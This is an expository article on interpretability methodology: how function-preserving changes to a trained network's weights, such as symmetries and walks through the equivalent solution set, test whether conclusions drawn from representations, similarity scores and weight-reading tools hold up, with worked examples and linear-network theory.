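# Moving a trained neural network through equivalent solutions to test mechanistic conclusions

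## What it means for two networks to be equivalent, and why it matters for interpretation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each unit acts on the units in the next layer. The first layer receives an input, such as the pixel values of an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the result. The last layer produces the output, such as one score for each possible label. The activity of the units between the input and the output is called hidden activity, and the pattern of hidden activity that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones.

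Researchers study a trained network's weights and hidden activity to work out what algorithm it uses. But large networks have more weights than their tasks require, and very many settings of those weights give the same outputs. An account of one network may therefore describe something every network doing the task must share, or only an accident of one training run. One way to check is to train more networks from other random starts, but training favors some solutions over others, and the new networks may resemble the old one for that reason alone. Another way is to take one trained network, called the anchor, change its weights in small steps that preserve its outputs, and then examine its weights and hidden activity again. This sequence of steps is called a walk. It stays within the equivalent solution set, which consists of all weight settings that give the same outputs, to within a stated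 tolerance, on stated inputs.

### A network with two weights

The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output:

f(x) = w2·w1·x

The hidden activity is w1·x, and the output multiplies it by w2. Suppose training has produced the anchor (w1, w2) = (1, 2), which doubles its input. Every other pair with w1·w2 = 2, such as (4, 0.5) or (−1, −2), computes the same function. Together these pairs form the equivalent solution set, a curve with two branches in the weight plane. An input of 3 gives an output of 6 everywhere on the curve, but the hidden activity is 3 at the anchor, 12 at (4, 0.5) and −3 at (−1, −2). Someone who recorded the hidden unit at the anchor and reported that it copies the input would be right about that network but wrong about every other network on the curve.

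We can draw the curve when there are only two weights, but with millions we need a local calculation to find the directions in which the curve runs. The calculation starts from the Jacobian, the table of rates at which the outputs change with each weight. Here the rates are w2·x for the first weight and w1·x for the second, so at the anchor, with x = 1, the Jacobian is J = (2, 1). If a network has several outputs, or we check it on several inputs, the Jacobian has one such row for each output on each input.

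The next ingredient is a measure of how far the outputs have drifted. The function-matching loss is half the mean squared difference between the current outputs and the anchor's outputs, which in this case is ½(w1·w2 − 2)². At the anchor it is zero and so is its slope, so what matters nearby is its curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes that curvature. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, whose method uses curvature to guide a walk, show that at the anchor the Hessian equals JᵀJ exactly. The only other term in it has the output difference as a factor, and that difference is zero there. For the two-weight network,

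JᵀJ = [[4, 2], [2, 1]]

The eigenvectors of a matrix are the directions it only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalues are the stretching factors. Here the eigenvalues add up to 5 (the sum of the diagonal) and multiply to 0 (the determinant, 4·1 − 2·2), so they are 5 and 0. The eigenvalue 5 belongs to the direction (2, 1), along which the output changes fastest. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to (1, −2). If w1 rises slightly and w2 falls by twice as much, the two effects on the output cancel to first order. Directions with eigenvalue 0 make up the null space. In trained networks many eigenvalues are close to zero but not exactly zero, so Huang and colleagues set a threshold and work with an approximate null space.

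### Comparing two interiors

A hidden activity of 3 is easy to compare with one of 12. For hundreds of units and thousands of inputs, researchers usually compare how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another. Let H be a matrix with one column of hidden activity per input. The representational similarity matrix is then

RSM = HᵀH

Each entry is the dot product of the hidden activity for two inputs, and it is large when both inputs drive the same units strongly.

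Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, turns two such matrices into one score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. One subtracts from each unit its average activity, computes the representational similarity matrices K and L of the two networks on the same inputs, and takes

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

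with each sum running over all pairs of inputs. A score of 1 means that the two arrangements are the same up to overall size, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

CKA ignores rotations of the hidden activity and uniform changes of scale, so in the two-weight network it equals 1 between any two points of the curve, even though the hidden activity differs. But CKA is sensitive to uneven stretching. For example, consider a network with two hidden units, each passing on a different one of two inputs, and an output that adds them. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, yet the CKA between the old and new hidden activity is about 0.71 on the four examples (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Kornblith and colleagues accepted this sensitivity deliberately, because training itself is sensitive to scale and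 because a score that ignored every invertible linear change would be the same for any two full-rank representations once a layer had at least as many units as there were examples.

Few people would say that the stretched network adds its inputs by a different method. A low CKA is evidence that the geometry of the hidden activity has changed, but it isn't enough to show that the algorithm has. High scores can also mislead. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the standard CKA estimator can inflate similarity when the sample of inputs is small, and describes an unbiased version that corrects for this.

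### Three strengths of equivalence

Saying that two networks give the same outputs means little without specifying the inputs. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) point out in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, that definitions of equivalence differ in whether the function or only the loss has to stay fixed, and in the data on which it has to stay fixed.

By the strictest standard, two networks are equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, write this as f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x) for all x, where θ is the weights and ρ is a change to them. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections meets this standard, as does the rescaling in the examples above. In both cases, one can prove the equality from the network's formula.

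Researchers have no such proof for most changes to a large network, so they instead match outputs on a probe set, a finite list of inputs, which gives a weaker guarantee. For example, if we add a constant to the small network, so that f(x) = w2·w1·x + b, the settings (w1, w2, b) = (1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both give 2 when x = 1, but they give 4 and 3 when x = 2. A larger and more varied probe set makes such differences easier to detect but can't rule them out. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two models may agree on a set of inputs merely because those inputs are easy, and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues list the finite probe set as a limitation of their method, so they test their altered networks on additional inputs.

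Getting the same task score is an even weaker form of equivalence. If the task is to say whether x is positive, and the sign of the output is the answer, the functions 2x and 5x both score perfectly. For a less trivial case, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained networks with two hidden units on XOR, where the right answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Training from random starts led to six distinct solutions in two families. Both families solve the task, but they compute different functions, and their representational similarity matrices are nearly uncorrelated. Theiss and colleagues also built larger networks that compute exactly the same function on every input, and found that these too can have nearly uncorrelated matrices, so representations can differ this much without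 any difference in function.

Huang and colleagues measured how much the choice of standard matters, using a vision transformer (an image classifier) with 22 million weights and a probe set of 512 labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They ran walks that pushed the representation away from the anchor's under three different constraints. Holding every output score on every photograph fixes 512,000 numbers, holding the loss on each photograph fixes 512, and holding the average loss fixes one. At a CKA distance (one minus CKA) of 0.6 from the anchor, the network still gave the anchor's top label on 99.3 percent of the probe photographs when the walk held all the scores, 87.5 percent when it held the loss on each photograph, and 79.3 percent when it held only the average loss. A walk that holds only the average can offset new errors on some photographs with gains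 on others.

### What an equivalent network can refute

Suppose a researcher studies a network that decides whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, and concludes that it works by sorting the list. This could be a claim about the network (this one sorts), about training (networks trained on this task tend to sort), or about the task (any network that performs it must sort).

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) supplies the counterexample. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this task by hand as transformers. Four sort the list and check the result, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They generated 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks score above 96 percent. If that accuracy counts as performing the task, the counting networks refute the claim about it. One counterexample is enough because the claim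 covers every network, but it must be equivalent in the sense the claim requires. A network that matches the anchor only on a probe set cannot refute a claim about all networks that compute the anchor's function on every input. The property must also be absent from the counterexample, not just hard for the chosen tool to detect.

The counting networks do not refute the claim about training. Sun and Toneva wrote them by hand, so their existence is no evidence about what training usually finds, and neither is the existence of a network reached by a walk. A claim about training is about how often training produces a property, so testing it requires a sample of independently trained networks. A walk can still help to explain the result. If all the trained networks share a property, and a walk reaches an equivalent network without it, then the task does not require the property and something in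 the training probably produced it.

The claim about the network also remains true, because the hidden unit at the anchor (1, 2) copies its input whatever the unit at (4, 0.5) does. An equivalent network can show, however, that the claim doesn't follow from the outputs alone. Inferring a shared function from a shared representation is no safer. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proved that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, and different functions with the same representation. The two-weight network is an example of the second case: with w1 = 1, the hidden activity is identical whether w2 is 2 or 5.

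It is harder to establish a claim about the task than to refute one. A continuous walk from (1, 2) along the curve never reaches (−1, −2), because it would have to pass through w1 = 0, where the product cannot be 2. A researcher who relied on such walks would always find w1 positive and might conclude that doubling a number requires a positive w1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their search is also local and cannot show whether separate regions of solutions exist.

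### An older version of the problem

Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty with living circuits. A small group of nerve cells in crustaceans produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of cell fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, covering every combination of five or six strengths for each of seven synapses and five or six variants of each cell. About 20 percent produced bursts in the right order. They then compared fifteen features of the rhythm, such as the length of a cycle, with recordings from 99 lobsters. On all fifteen features, 452,516 circuits (2.2 percent of the total) fell within the natural range.

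Among those circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength in the tested range, from absent to strong enough to pin the receiving cell's voltage. Most synapses still varied over the whole range among circuits that came within 10 percent of a chosen rhythm on every feature. The seventh synapse, which runs from the follower cell LP to the other follower cell, PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the realistic circuits, although the tested range ran to 100. It is also weak in the real animal. This is the only one of the seven strengths that we have good reason to think the task requires.

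It is unclear whether real lobsters use all this freedom. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned the conclusion that animals build their circuits with widely varying parameters, and also whether a database of simulations is the right tool for deciding it. Their criticism is reasonable, because simulations can show which circuits would work, but finding out which ones occur requires measuring animals. If individuals do differ in this way, experiments become harder to interpret. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives the example of a drug that blocks one ion current in several animals. The drug may weaken the rhythm modestly on average, but what the current does in any one animal depends on the rest of that animal's circuit.

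## Exact symmetries as a test of tools that read networks

A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that keeps its output the same on every possible input. Researchers can use symmetries to test, with little effort, the tools they use to study networks. They apply a symmetry to a trained network and run the tool on both the original and the changed network. Both compute the same function, so any difference in the results comes from how the weights encode that function.

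### Four changes that preserve the function

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. Take a network with one input and two such units:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 1)

The −1 is a bias, a constant that a unit adds to its weighted input. There are at least four ways to rewrite this network without changing f:

- **Permutation:** list the two units in the other order, along with their connections.
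- **Rescaling:** multiply everything that enters the first unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. ReLU(10x) equals 10·ReLU(x), so the two factors cancel, as they would for any positive number.
- **Duplication:** replace the second unit with two copies whose outgoing weights add up to 3, such as 1 and 2.
- **Zero-output unit:** add a unit that computes anything at all, such as ReLU(4 − x), and give it an outgoing weight of 0.

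| Network | Hidden activity at x = 1 | Hidden activity at x = 2 | Outgoing weights | Similarity matrix HᵀH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | [[1, 2], [2, 5]] |
| Permuted | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | [[1, 2], [2, 5]] |
| Rescaled | (10, 0) | (20, 1) | (0.2, 3) | [[100, 200], [200, 401]] |
| Duplicated | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 2) | [[1, 2], [2, 6]] |
| Zero-output unit added | (1, 0, 3) | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 3, 0) | [[10, 8], [8, 9]] |

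All five networks output 2 at x = 1 and 7 at x = 2. Permutation only reorders the hidden units, so the representational similarity matrix stays the same. The other three transformations change the activity itself. Each diagonal entry of the matrix is the sum of squared hidden activity for one input. The entry for x = 2 is larger in the original network, but adding the zero-output unit makes the entry for x = 1 larger.

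Rescaling is continuous, so a walk can follow it in small steps. If the network has spare units, a walk can also use duplicates and zero-output units. It can gradually move outgoing weight from one duplicate to the other, and it can set the incoming weights of a zero-output unit to any values.

### How far the similarity matrix can move

Theiss and colleagues worked out how much these changes can do to a network with one hidden layer. They divide the similarity matrix into an essential part, which comes from features that the function needs, and an auxiliary part, which comes from features whose effects on the output cancel. For the network with the added unit, the division is

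[[10, 8], [8, 9]] = [[1, 2], [2, 5]] + [[9, 6], [6, 4]]

Rescaling can give each unit's contribution any positive weight, so one can enlarge the auxiliary part until it dominates. Theiss and colleagues proved that widening a ReLU network expands the range of similarity scores it can have with a fixed reference, such as a similarity matrix from brain recordings, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function the network computes. If no image in the test set is an exact weighted combination of the others, which is almost always true when there are more pixels than images, the correlation with any reference can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For P images this takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 extra units, which is 44 for 10 images and 4,949 for 100.

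So a high correlation with a brain area does not by itself show what a network computes. But the proof shows only that such contrived hidden activity is possible, and trained networks may rarely have it. Theiss and colleagues also identify a rule that would remove most of the freedom, which is to choose the equivalent network with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example, the first unit's incoming weight of 1 and outgoing weight of 2 would both become √2, which keeps their product at 2 and lowers the sum of their squares from 5 to 4. When the minimum meets certain conditions, the auxiliary part vanishes and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. The similarity matrix is then the same at every width. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which moves the network toward this minimum, but the network need not reach it.

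### Readers of weights

Some researchers train one network to read the weights of another. A common test case is the neural field, a small network that stores a single image by mapping the coordinates of each point to its colour. The weight reader classifies the object in the image from the field's weights. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, tested whether such readers depend on the image or on incidental features of the weights.

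The fields in their largest test use sine functions instead of ReLUs. A hidden unit outputs sin(ω(w·h + b)), where h is the activity it receives, b is its bias and ω is a fixed frequency. Sine repeats every 2π, so adding 2π/ω to b doesn't change the output. Cha and colleagues used 60,000 fields, one for each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept 10,000 for testing. They trained three copies of each of two published readers. HiddenProbe runs the field at a set of learned coordinates and uses both the hidden responses and the outputs, while ProbeGen uses only the outputs. They then shifted the hidden biases of the test fields by one or three whole periods, with random signs.

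One-period shifts changed 7.3 percent of HiddenProbe's predictions but lowered its accuracy only from 57.8 to 57.6 percent. Three-period shifts changed 22.0 percent of predictions and lowered accuracy to 54.4 percent. None of ProbeGen's predictions changed, so its accuracy stayed at 57.3 percent. Accuracy understates the changes in predictions because new errors and new correct answers offset each other. Reversing the signs of a sine unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which is also a symmetry, changed 10.5 percent of HiddenProbe's predictions but raised its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

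These symmetries are exact mathematically but only approximate in computer arithmetic. In the original software's low-precision arithmetic, rounding can substantially alter a shifted field, so Cha and colleagues computed the fields in 64-bit arithmetic and confirmed that the outputs differed by at most about 10⁻¹⁴.

The effects were larger in their other experiments. In one with 400 test images, one-period shifts changed 61.6 percent of HiddenProbe's predictions. In another, on ReLU fields that stored six simple shapes, a reader designed to ignore the order of the units fell from 96.7 to 20.0 percent accuracy when the fields' units were both permuted and rescaled. Guessing would give about 17 percent.

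In the 400-image experiment, Cha and colleagues tried adding random one-period bias shifts to the readers' training data. Accuracy then held up under one-period shifts, but 18.0 percent of predictions still changed, and 43.5 percent changed under three-period shifts. Building the symmetry into the reader worked better. When the team wrapped each sine unit's input into a single period before passing it to the reader, bias shifts changed no predictions, and accuracy on the original fields was 29.3 percent, compared with 30.0 percent before.

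Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because a reader can pass without identifying the network's function. A reader that always gives the same answer passes. A reader might also pass by relying on statistics of trained weights, such as their overall size, that happen to correlate with what the network does. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (Kumar and Najan, 2026) calls these statistics fingerprints. If the symmetry preserves a fingerprint, a reader that relies on it gives the same correct answer as before.

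Kumar and Najan propose the opposite edit as a complement, permuting the outgoing weights but leaving the hidden units in place. In the two-unit example this gives 3·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1), which outputs 8 at x = 2 instead of 7, although each layer still contains the same numbers. They built 24 small networks in which a fingerprint rule predicted the original answers well, and gave them to the language model Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched on. Where the edit changed the right answer, the model gave the new answer 90.6 percent of the time and the old one 1.0 percent of the time. This is good evidence that it calculated the outputs of these networks. It is unclear how far the result extends, because none of the collections of ordinary trained networks that Kumar and Najan examined met their conditions for an informative test.

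### Metrics computed from weights alone

Other tools compute a number from the weights alone, which is used to judge how well a network or layer has been trained. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) examines a family of such metrics based on the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. Most of these metrics fail a simple symmetry test. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number b and dividing the next layer's by b leaves the function of a ReLU network unchanged, but the first layer's eigenvalues are multiplied by b². The largest eigenvalue, or the sum of all of them, can therefore be made arbitrarily large or small.

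The best-known metric in the family, alpha, passes this test. Alpha is the exponent of the power law that best fits the distribution of the eigenvalues, and it depends on their ratios, which rescaling preserves. Its proponents hold that well-trained models have alpha between 2 and 6 in most layers. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested alpha with a cruder intervention, resetting one layer at a time to its values from before training. In 100 networks that classify handwritten digits with about 97 percent accuracy, resetting any one of three later hidden layers lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points, but often moved that layer's alpha far outside the range of 2 to 6.

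They describe these resets as function-preserving, but the altered networks labeled 3 to 4 percent of test images differently. A defender of alpha could also argue that a measure of training should change when a layer is reset, because that layer is then untrained. Two other results are harder for that defender to explain. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, many layers still had alpha between 2 and 6 after Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced their weights with random ones, although the network's accuracy had fallen to about chance. They also trained networks while holding alpha at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20 in every layer, and all three groups performed about equally well. The case against alpha therefore rests on experiments, most of which don't involve exact symmetries, rather than on a proof like the one against the size-based metrics.

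### Using quantities that symmetries leave unchanged

A natural response is to describe networks with quantities that symmetries cannot alter. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, studies one of these, the knowledge matrix. Near almost any input x, each ReLU in a network is either on or off, and the network reduces to a linear formula, f(x′) = Jx′ + c, where J contains the slopes and c the constants. The knowledge matrix is

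M(x) = [J·diag(x) | c]

The knowledge matrix has one row per output. Each column except the last gives the contribution of one input coordinate, which is its slope times its value, and the last column gives the combined effect of the biases. Each row adds up to the corresponding output. In the two-unit network, both units are on at x = 2, where the function is 5x − 3. The knowledge matrix there is [10 | −3], which adds up to 7, and it is the same for all five networks in the table.

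The slopes and constants depend only on the function, so any two ReLU networks that compute the same function around x have the same knowledge matrix there, even if their architectures differ. The only exceptions are inputs at which a unit in either network is just switching on or off. Armenta notes that for ReLU networks the matrix contains the same information as the established method of multiplying each input by its gradient, plus a column for the biases.

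A network's hidden activity can change even when its function does not. Armenta took three classifiers of ImageNet photographs and rescaled their units by random factors between 0 and 2, with compensating changes elsewhere that kept each network's function the same. When the last hidden layer was compared before and after rescaling on 25,000 photographs, the average CKA similarity was between 0.90 and 0.94. Pairs of networks with different architectures scored between 0.36 and 0.54, so CKA still clearly separated the rescaled copies from networks that really were different. But a wider range of factors could lower the copies' scores further.

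The knowledge matrix's invariance also limits what it can reveal. Two units that both compute ReLU(x) can produce 3·ReLU(x) with outgoing weights of 1 and 2, or of 1.5 and 1.5. Armenta uses a pair of this kind to prove that networks can split a computation differently between their units and still have the same knowledge matrix at every input. Two ReLU networks that computed the same function by different algorithms would also have the same knowledge matrix, except at inputs where a unit switches on or off. Identifying which algorithm a network uses therefore requires something that differs between equivalent networks.

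The matrix is also fragile when equivalence is only approximate, as it is on most walks. Armenta proves that two networks can agree to within any tolerance on every input while their knowledge matrices differ by any amount, because a tiny ripple in the output can be very steep. Invariance also doesn't make a quantity useful for a given task. When Armenta used the matrix to detect images altered to mislead a classifier, using the last hidden layer instead worked better for all 16 kinds of attack. Cha and colleagues found something similar with fields that store handwritten digits. They removed the effects of permutation and rescaling by putting the hidden units into a standard order and scale. A reader given these units and their outgoing weights reached 38.7 percent accuracy. When they first combined the same information into the field's outputs, accuracy rose to 81.5 percent.

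### Equivalent networks that these symmetries miss

A tool that passes all of these tests has still been tested on only part of the set of equivalent solutions. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their list of symmetries is complete, and it covers only changes within one hidden layer. Deeper networks have other equivalent solutions. For example, a ReLU in the second hidden layer receives only positive or zero inputs from the first, so if its incoming weights are all negative and its bias is zero, it never switches on. Those weights can then take any other negative values without affecting the output.

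More networks count as equivalent when the outputs have to match only on a probe set. The network ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x − 0.75) agrees with the original two-unit network at every input from 1 upward, but at x = 0.9 it gives 1.5 instead of 1.8. If the probe set contains only inputs of 1 or more, both networks are in the equivalent solution set. The second unit switches on at 0.75 in the new network and at 1 in the original, and none of the four symmetries can move that point. A walk that checks only the outputs on the probe set can move it gradually, by raising the second outgoing weight from 3 to 4 and adjusting the other weight and the bias to compensate.

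## Two-layer linear networks, where the whole solution set is known

Braun and colleagues derived a complete description of the equivalent solutions of two-layer linear networks, which nobody has done for general ReLU networks. We can use it to calculate how far a walk through these solutions can change the hidden activity, and which extra requirements would prevent the change.

A two-layer linear network has no ReLU or other nonlinearity. Its output is

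ŷ = W2·W1·x

A two-layer linear network is the two-weight network from the first section with matrices in place of single weights. The hidden activity is W1·x, and the readout, W2, maps it to the outputs. As before, many pairs of W1 and W2 have the same product, W2·W1, but produce different hidden activity.

Training lowers the mean squared difference between the outputs and the targets y over P examples. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, every local minimum of this loss is a global one, as Laurent and von Brecht proved in 2018. A pair of matrices reaches the minimum exactly when

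W2·W1·Σxx = Σyx

Here Σxx is the average of x·xᵀ over the examples and Σyx is the average of y·xᵀ. All pairs that satisfy the condition give the same outputs on the training inputs, so the training inputs serve as the probe set.

### Relevant, irrelevant and unobserved inputs

Suppose a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output is trained on two examples: the input (1, 0, 0) with target 4, and the input (0, 1, 0) with target 0. The first coordinate is relevant because the target depends on it. The second is irrelevant because it varies but should not affect the output. The third is unobserved because it is always 0. In real data, these categories rarely match single coordinates, so Braun and colleagues define them as directions in the input space.

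Let p, q and r be the columns of W1, each of which is the hidden activity that one coordinate produces on its own, and let u be the single row of W2. The optimality condition requires u·p = 4 and u·q = 0 but does not constrain r.

Braun and colleagues call every pair that meets the condition a general solution. They then define three narrower families by minimizing some quantity, measuring the size of a matrix as the sum of its squared entries.

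| Family | What is as small as possible | Conditions in the example | Similarity matrix of the two training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Only the training loss | u·p = 4, u·q = 0 | Almost any |
| Least-squares | Size of W2·W1 | Also u·r = 0 | Almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activity plus size of W2 | p = u with length 2, q = 0, r free | [[4, 0], [0, 0]] |
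| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W1 plus size of W2 | p = u with length 2, q = 0, r = 0 | [[4, 0], [0, 0]] |

Every minimum weight-norm solution is also a least-squares solution, but a minimum representation-norm solution need not be, because its response to unobserved inputs is unconstrained. The two minimum-norm families share a similarity matrix here because the two observed coordinates vary equally. If the coordinates varied unequally, the matrices would generally differ.

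### The formulas

The matrix that linear regression would find is Σyx·Σxx⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that lack one. Its singular value decomposition is U·S·Vᵀ. The columns of V are the relevant input directions, the columns of U are the output directions they drive, and the diagonal matrix S contains the strength of each connection. All minimum weight-norm solutions have the form

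W1 = R·√S·Vᵀ

W2 = U·√S·Rᵀ

where R is any matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. W1 measures the input along each relevant direction, multiplies the result by the square root of the strength, and assigns it to a direction in the hidden layer. W2 reverses the assignment and multiplies by the square root again. Since Rᵀ·R is the identity matrix, the product is U·S·Vᵀ whatever R is. In the example S is 4, so p and u are both twice the same unit vector, which can point anywhere.

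The general solution has more terms:

W1 = Q·√S·Vᵀ + Γ1·Pi + Γ2·Pu

W2 = U·√S·Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ3·(I − H·H⁺)

- Q·√S·Vᵀ and U·√S·Q⁺ perform the task. Q replaces R, but its columns only have to be linearly independent, so it can stretch and skew the hidden activity as well as rotate it. Q⁺ undoes the distortion.
- Γ1·Pi sends the irrelevant part of the input into the hidden layer. Pi picks out that part, and Γ1 is almost arbitrary.
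- Ψ cancels any irrelevant signal that would otherwise reach the output. It can do this only if the signal also appears in hidden directions that the relevant inputs don't use, which is the one restriction on Γ1.
- Γ2·Pu does the same for the unobserved part of the input as Γ1·Pi does for the irrelevant part, and Γ2 is completely free.
- Γ3·(I − H·H⁺) reads from hidden directions that no training input activates. H is the hidden activity on the training inputs, and Γ3 is also free.

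Least-squares solutions have one more correction, which stops unobserved inputs from affecting the output.

For example, if p = (1, 0) and q = (1, 0.1), the two training inputs produce almost the same hidden activity, but the outputs must be 4 and 0. The task term of the readout is (4, 0), which gives 4 for both inputs. Ψ is (0, −40), which adds nothing for the first input and subtracts 4 for the second, so the full readout (4, −40) is correct on both.

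### Task-agnostic and task-specific representations

The similarity matrix of this network is [[1, 1], [1, 1.01]], which suggests that the network treats the two inputs alike. Other general solutions could make the irrelevant input dominate the matrix. Braun and colleagues showed this freedom with 16 items, such as a pea, each coded as a random vector of 16 numbers. The network had to output each item's place in a hierarchy of categories, such as plant or animal, as 31 yes-or-no values. They found an optimal network whose hidden activity, plotted as a grid of items and units, is a picture of an elephant. This is possible because the 16 random vectors are linearly independent, so W1 can map them to any 16 hidden patterns. If those patterns are also linearly independent, some W2 maps them to the right targets.

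Braun and colleagues call a representation task-agnostic if its similarity matrix depends on which of the optimal weights the network happens to have. They call it task-specific if the training data determine the matrix completely. Minimum weight-norm solutions are task-specific, as substituting the formula for W1 shows:

HᵀH = Xᵀ·V·√S·Rᵀ·R·√S·Vᵀ·X = Xᵀ·V·S·Vᵀ·X

where X has one column per training input. R has disappeared, so rotating the hidden activity changes what individual units do but not the similarity matrix. The same happens in the minimum representation-norm family. If the training inputs are linearly independent, the matrix there is the square root of YᵀY, the similarity matrix of the targets. In the hierarchy task, it showed the categories clearly even though the activity of the units looked random. The minimum weight-norm matrix mixed the hierarchy with the similarities between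 the random input vectors.

The name "task-specific" can be misleading, because the elephant network performs the task equally well. Task-specific representations result from both the task and a preference for small weights or small activity, so finding them in many trained networks supports only a claim about training.

### Three comparison methods during a walk

Braun and colleagues next took random walks through three of the families, for a task with six inputs, two outputs and four training examples. In the least-squares family, at each step they randomly perturbed all the weights, used gradient descent to return to the solution set, and then restored the family's extra constraints. In the minimum-norm families, they varied R randomly and calculated the weights from the formulas, so these walks could not leave the solution set.

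They first examined linear predictivity, how well a linear regression predicts one network's hidden activity from another's. Neuroscientists often use it to compare vision models with brains. Pairs of networks with the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs with different functions. The choice of family mattered more. Least-squares networks predicted the others well, but task-specific networks predicted least-squares networks poorly. This is because least-squares networks can carry both relevant and irrelevant information in their hidden activity, and a regression can discard the irrelevant part but can't reconstruct it from a network that never encoded it. A high score may therefore mean only that the source network retains a lot of information about its input.

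Representational similarity analysis, which correlates the similarity matrices of two networks, was no more reliable for task-agnostic networks. When either network was a least-squares network, the correlation rose and fell unpredictably during the walk, whether or not the functions matched. Between task-specific networks it stayed constant, although a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function. The size of the fluctuations means little, because four inputs form only six pairs and a correlation over so few values changes easily. The formulas are better evidence because they show that the similarity matrices themselves can change almost without limit.

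The third method was to fit a linear decoder to the hidden activity at the start of a walk and then keep it fixed. Its error soon rose, although the network's own outputs stayed correct. A rotation alone can cause this. If p and u both rotate from (2, 0) to (0, 2), the network still outputs 4 for the first input, but a decoder fixed at (2, 0) now outputs 0.

### Which kinds of robustness select task-specific representations

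Trained networks and brains often have representations that reflect the task, even though many others would work. To find out why, Braun and colleagues tested whether such representations help with generalising to new data, tolerating noise in the inputs, or tolerating noise in the weights.

Task-specific representations don't make a network generalise better. All optimal networks give the same outputs on the training inputs, so they can differ on new data only through their response to unobserved directions. In the example, if the third coordinate added 3 to the target, the best network would have u·r = 3. We can choose r to achieve this whatever p and q are, so the network's hidden activity on the training inputs is no guide to how well it generalises.

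Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, found a similar separation in networks trained by gradient descent on different noisy datasets. They measured how well an input's neighbours in one network's hidden activity predict its neighbours in another's. As the training set grew, this alignment dipped when the number of examples was close to the number of input dimensions, and better generalisation did not always come with closer alignment. The networks also computed somewhat different functions because they learned from different data, so the experiment complements the theorem but does not test it directly.

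Noise in the inputs doesn't favour task-specific representations either. If we add random noise ξ to an input, the output changes by W2·W1·ξ. For independent noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, the expected loss rises by

(σ²/2)·‖W2·W1‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Only the product of the two matrices appears, so how the network divides the computation between its layers has no effect. The least-squares solutions minimise this quantity, and they include the elephant network.

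Noise in the weights has a different effect. Adding random matrices Ξ1 and Ξ2 to W1 and W2 changes the output by

W2·Ξ1·x + Ξ2·W1·x + Ξ2·Ξ1·x

A large readout amplifies errors in the first layer, and large hidden activity amplifies errors in the readout. The three terms are uncorrelated and average to zero, so their expected squares add up. The last one doesn't depend on the original weights. With a suitable choice of noise levels for the two layers, the expected loss then rises by

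(1/2P)·(‖W1·X‖² + ‖W2‖² + constant)

Apart from constants, this quantity defines the minimum representation-norm family, so the solutions most robust to weight noise are exactly the members of that family. For other noise levels, the result holds up to constant factors. In the example, the first two terms sum to 8 for a task-specific network but to about 1,618 for the network with the readout (4, −40). The two networks are equally robust to input noise if neither responds to the third input.

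The theorem explains why a system that must tolerate unreliable weights would benefit from task-specific representations. It doesn't show that trained networks or brains acquire them for this reason. Braun and colleagues make no assumption about how a network learns, and a penalty on large weights would favour task-specific solutions even without noise. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (2026) gives some evidence that noise can have this kind of effect during learning. In linear recurrent networks, noise narrowed the range of solutions and made the result depend much less on the starting weights. That theory covers only a simple task with one time scale.

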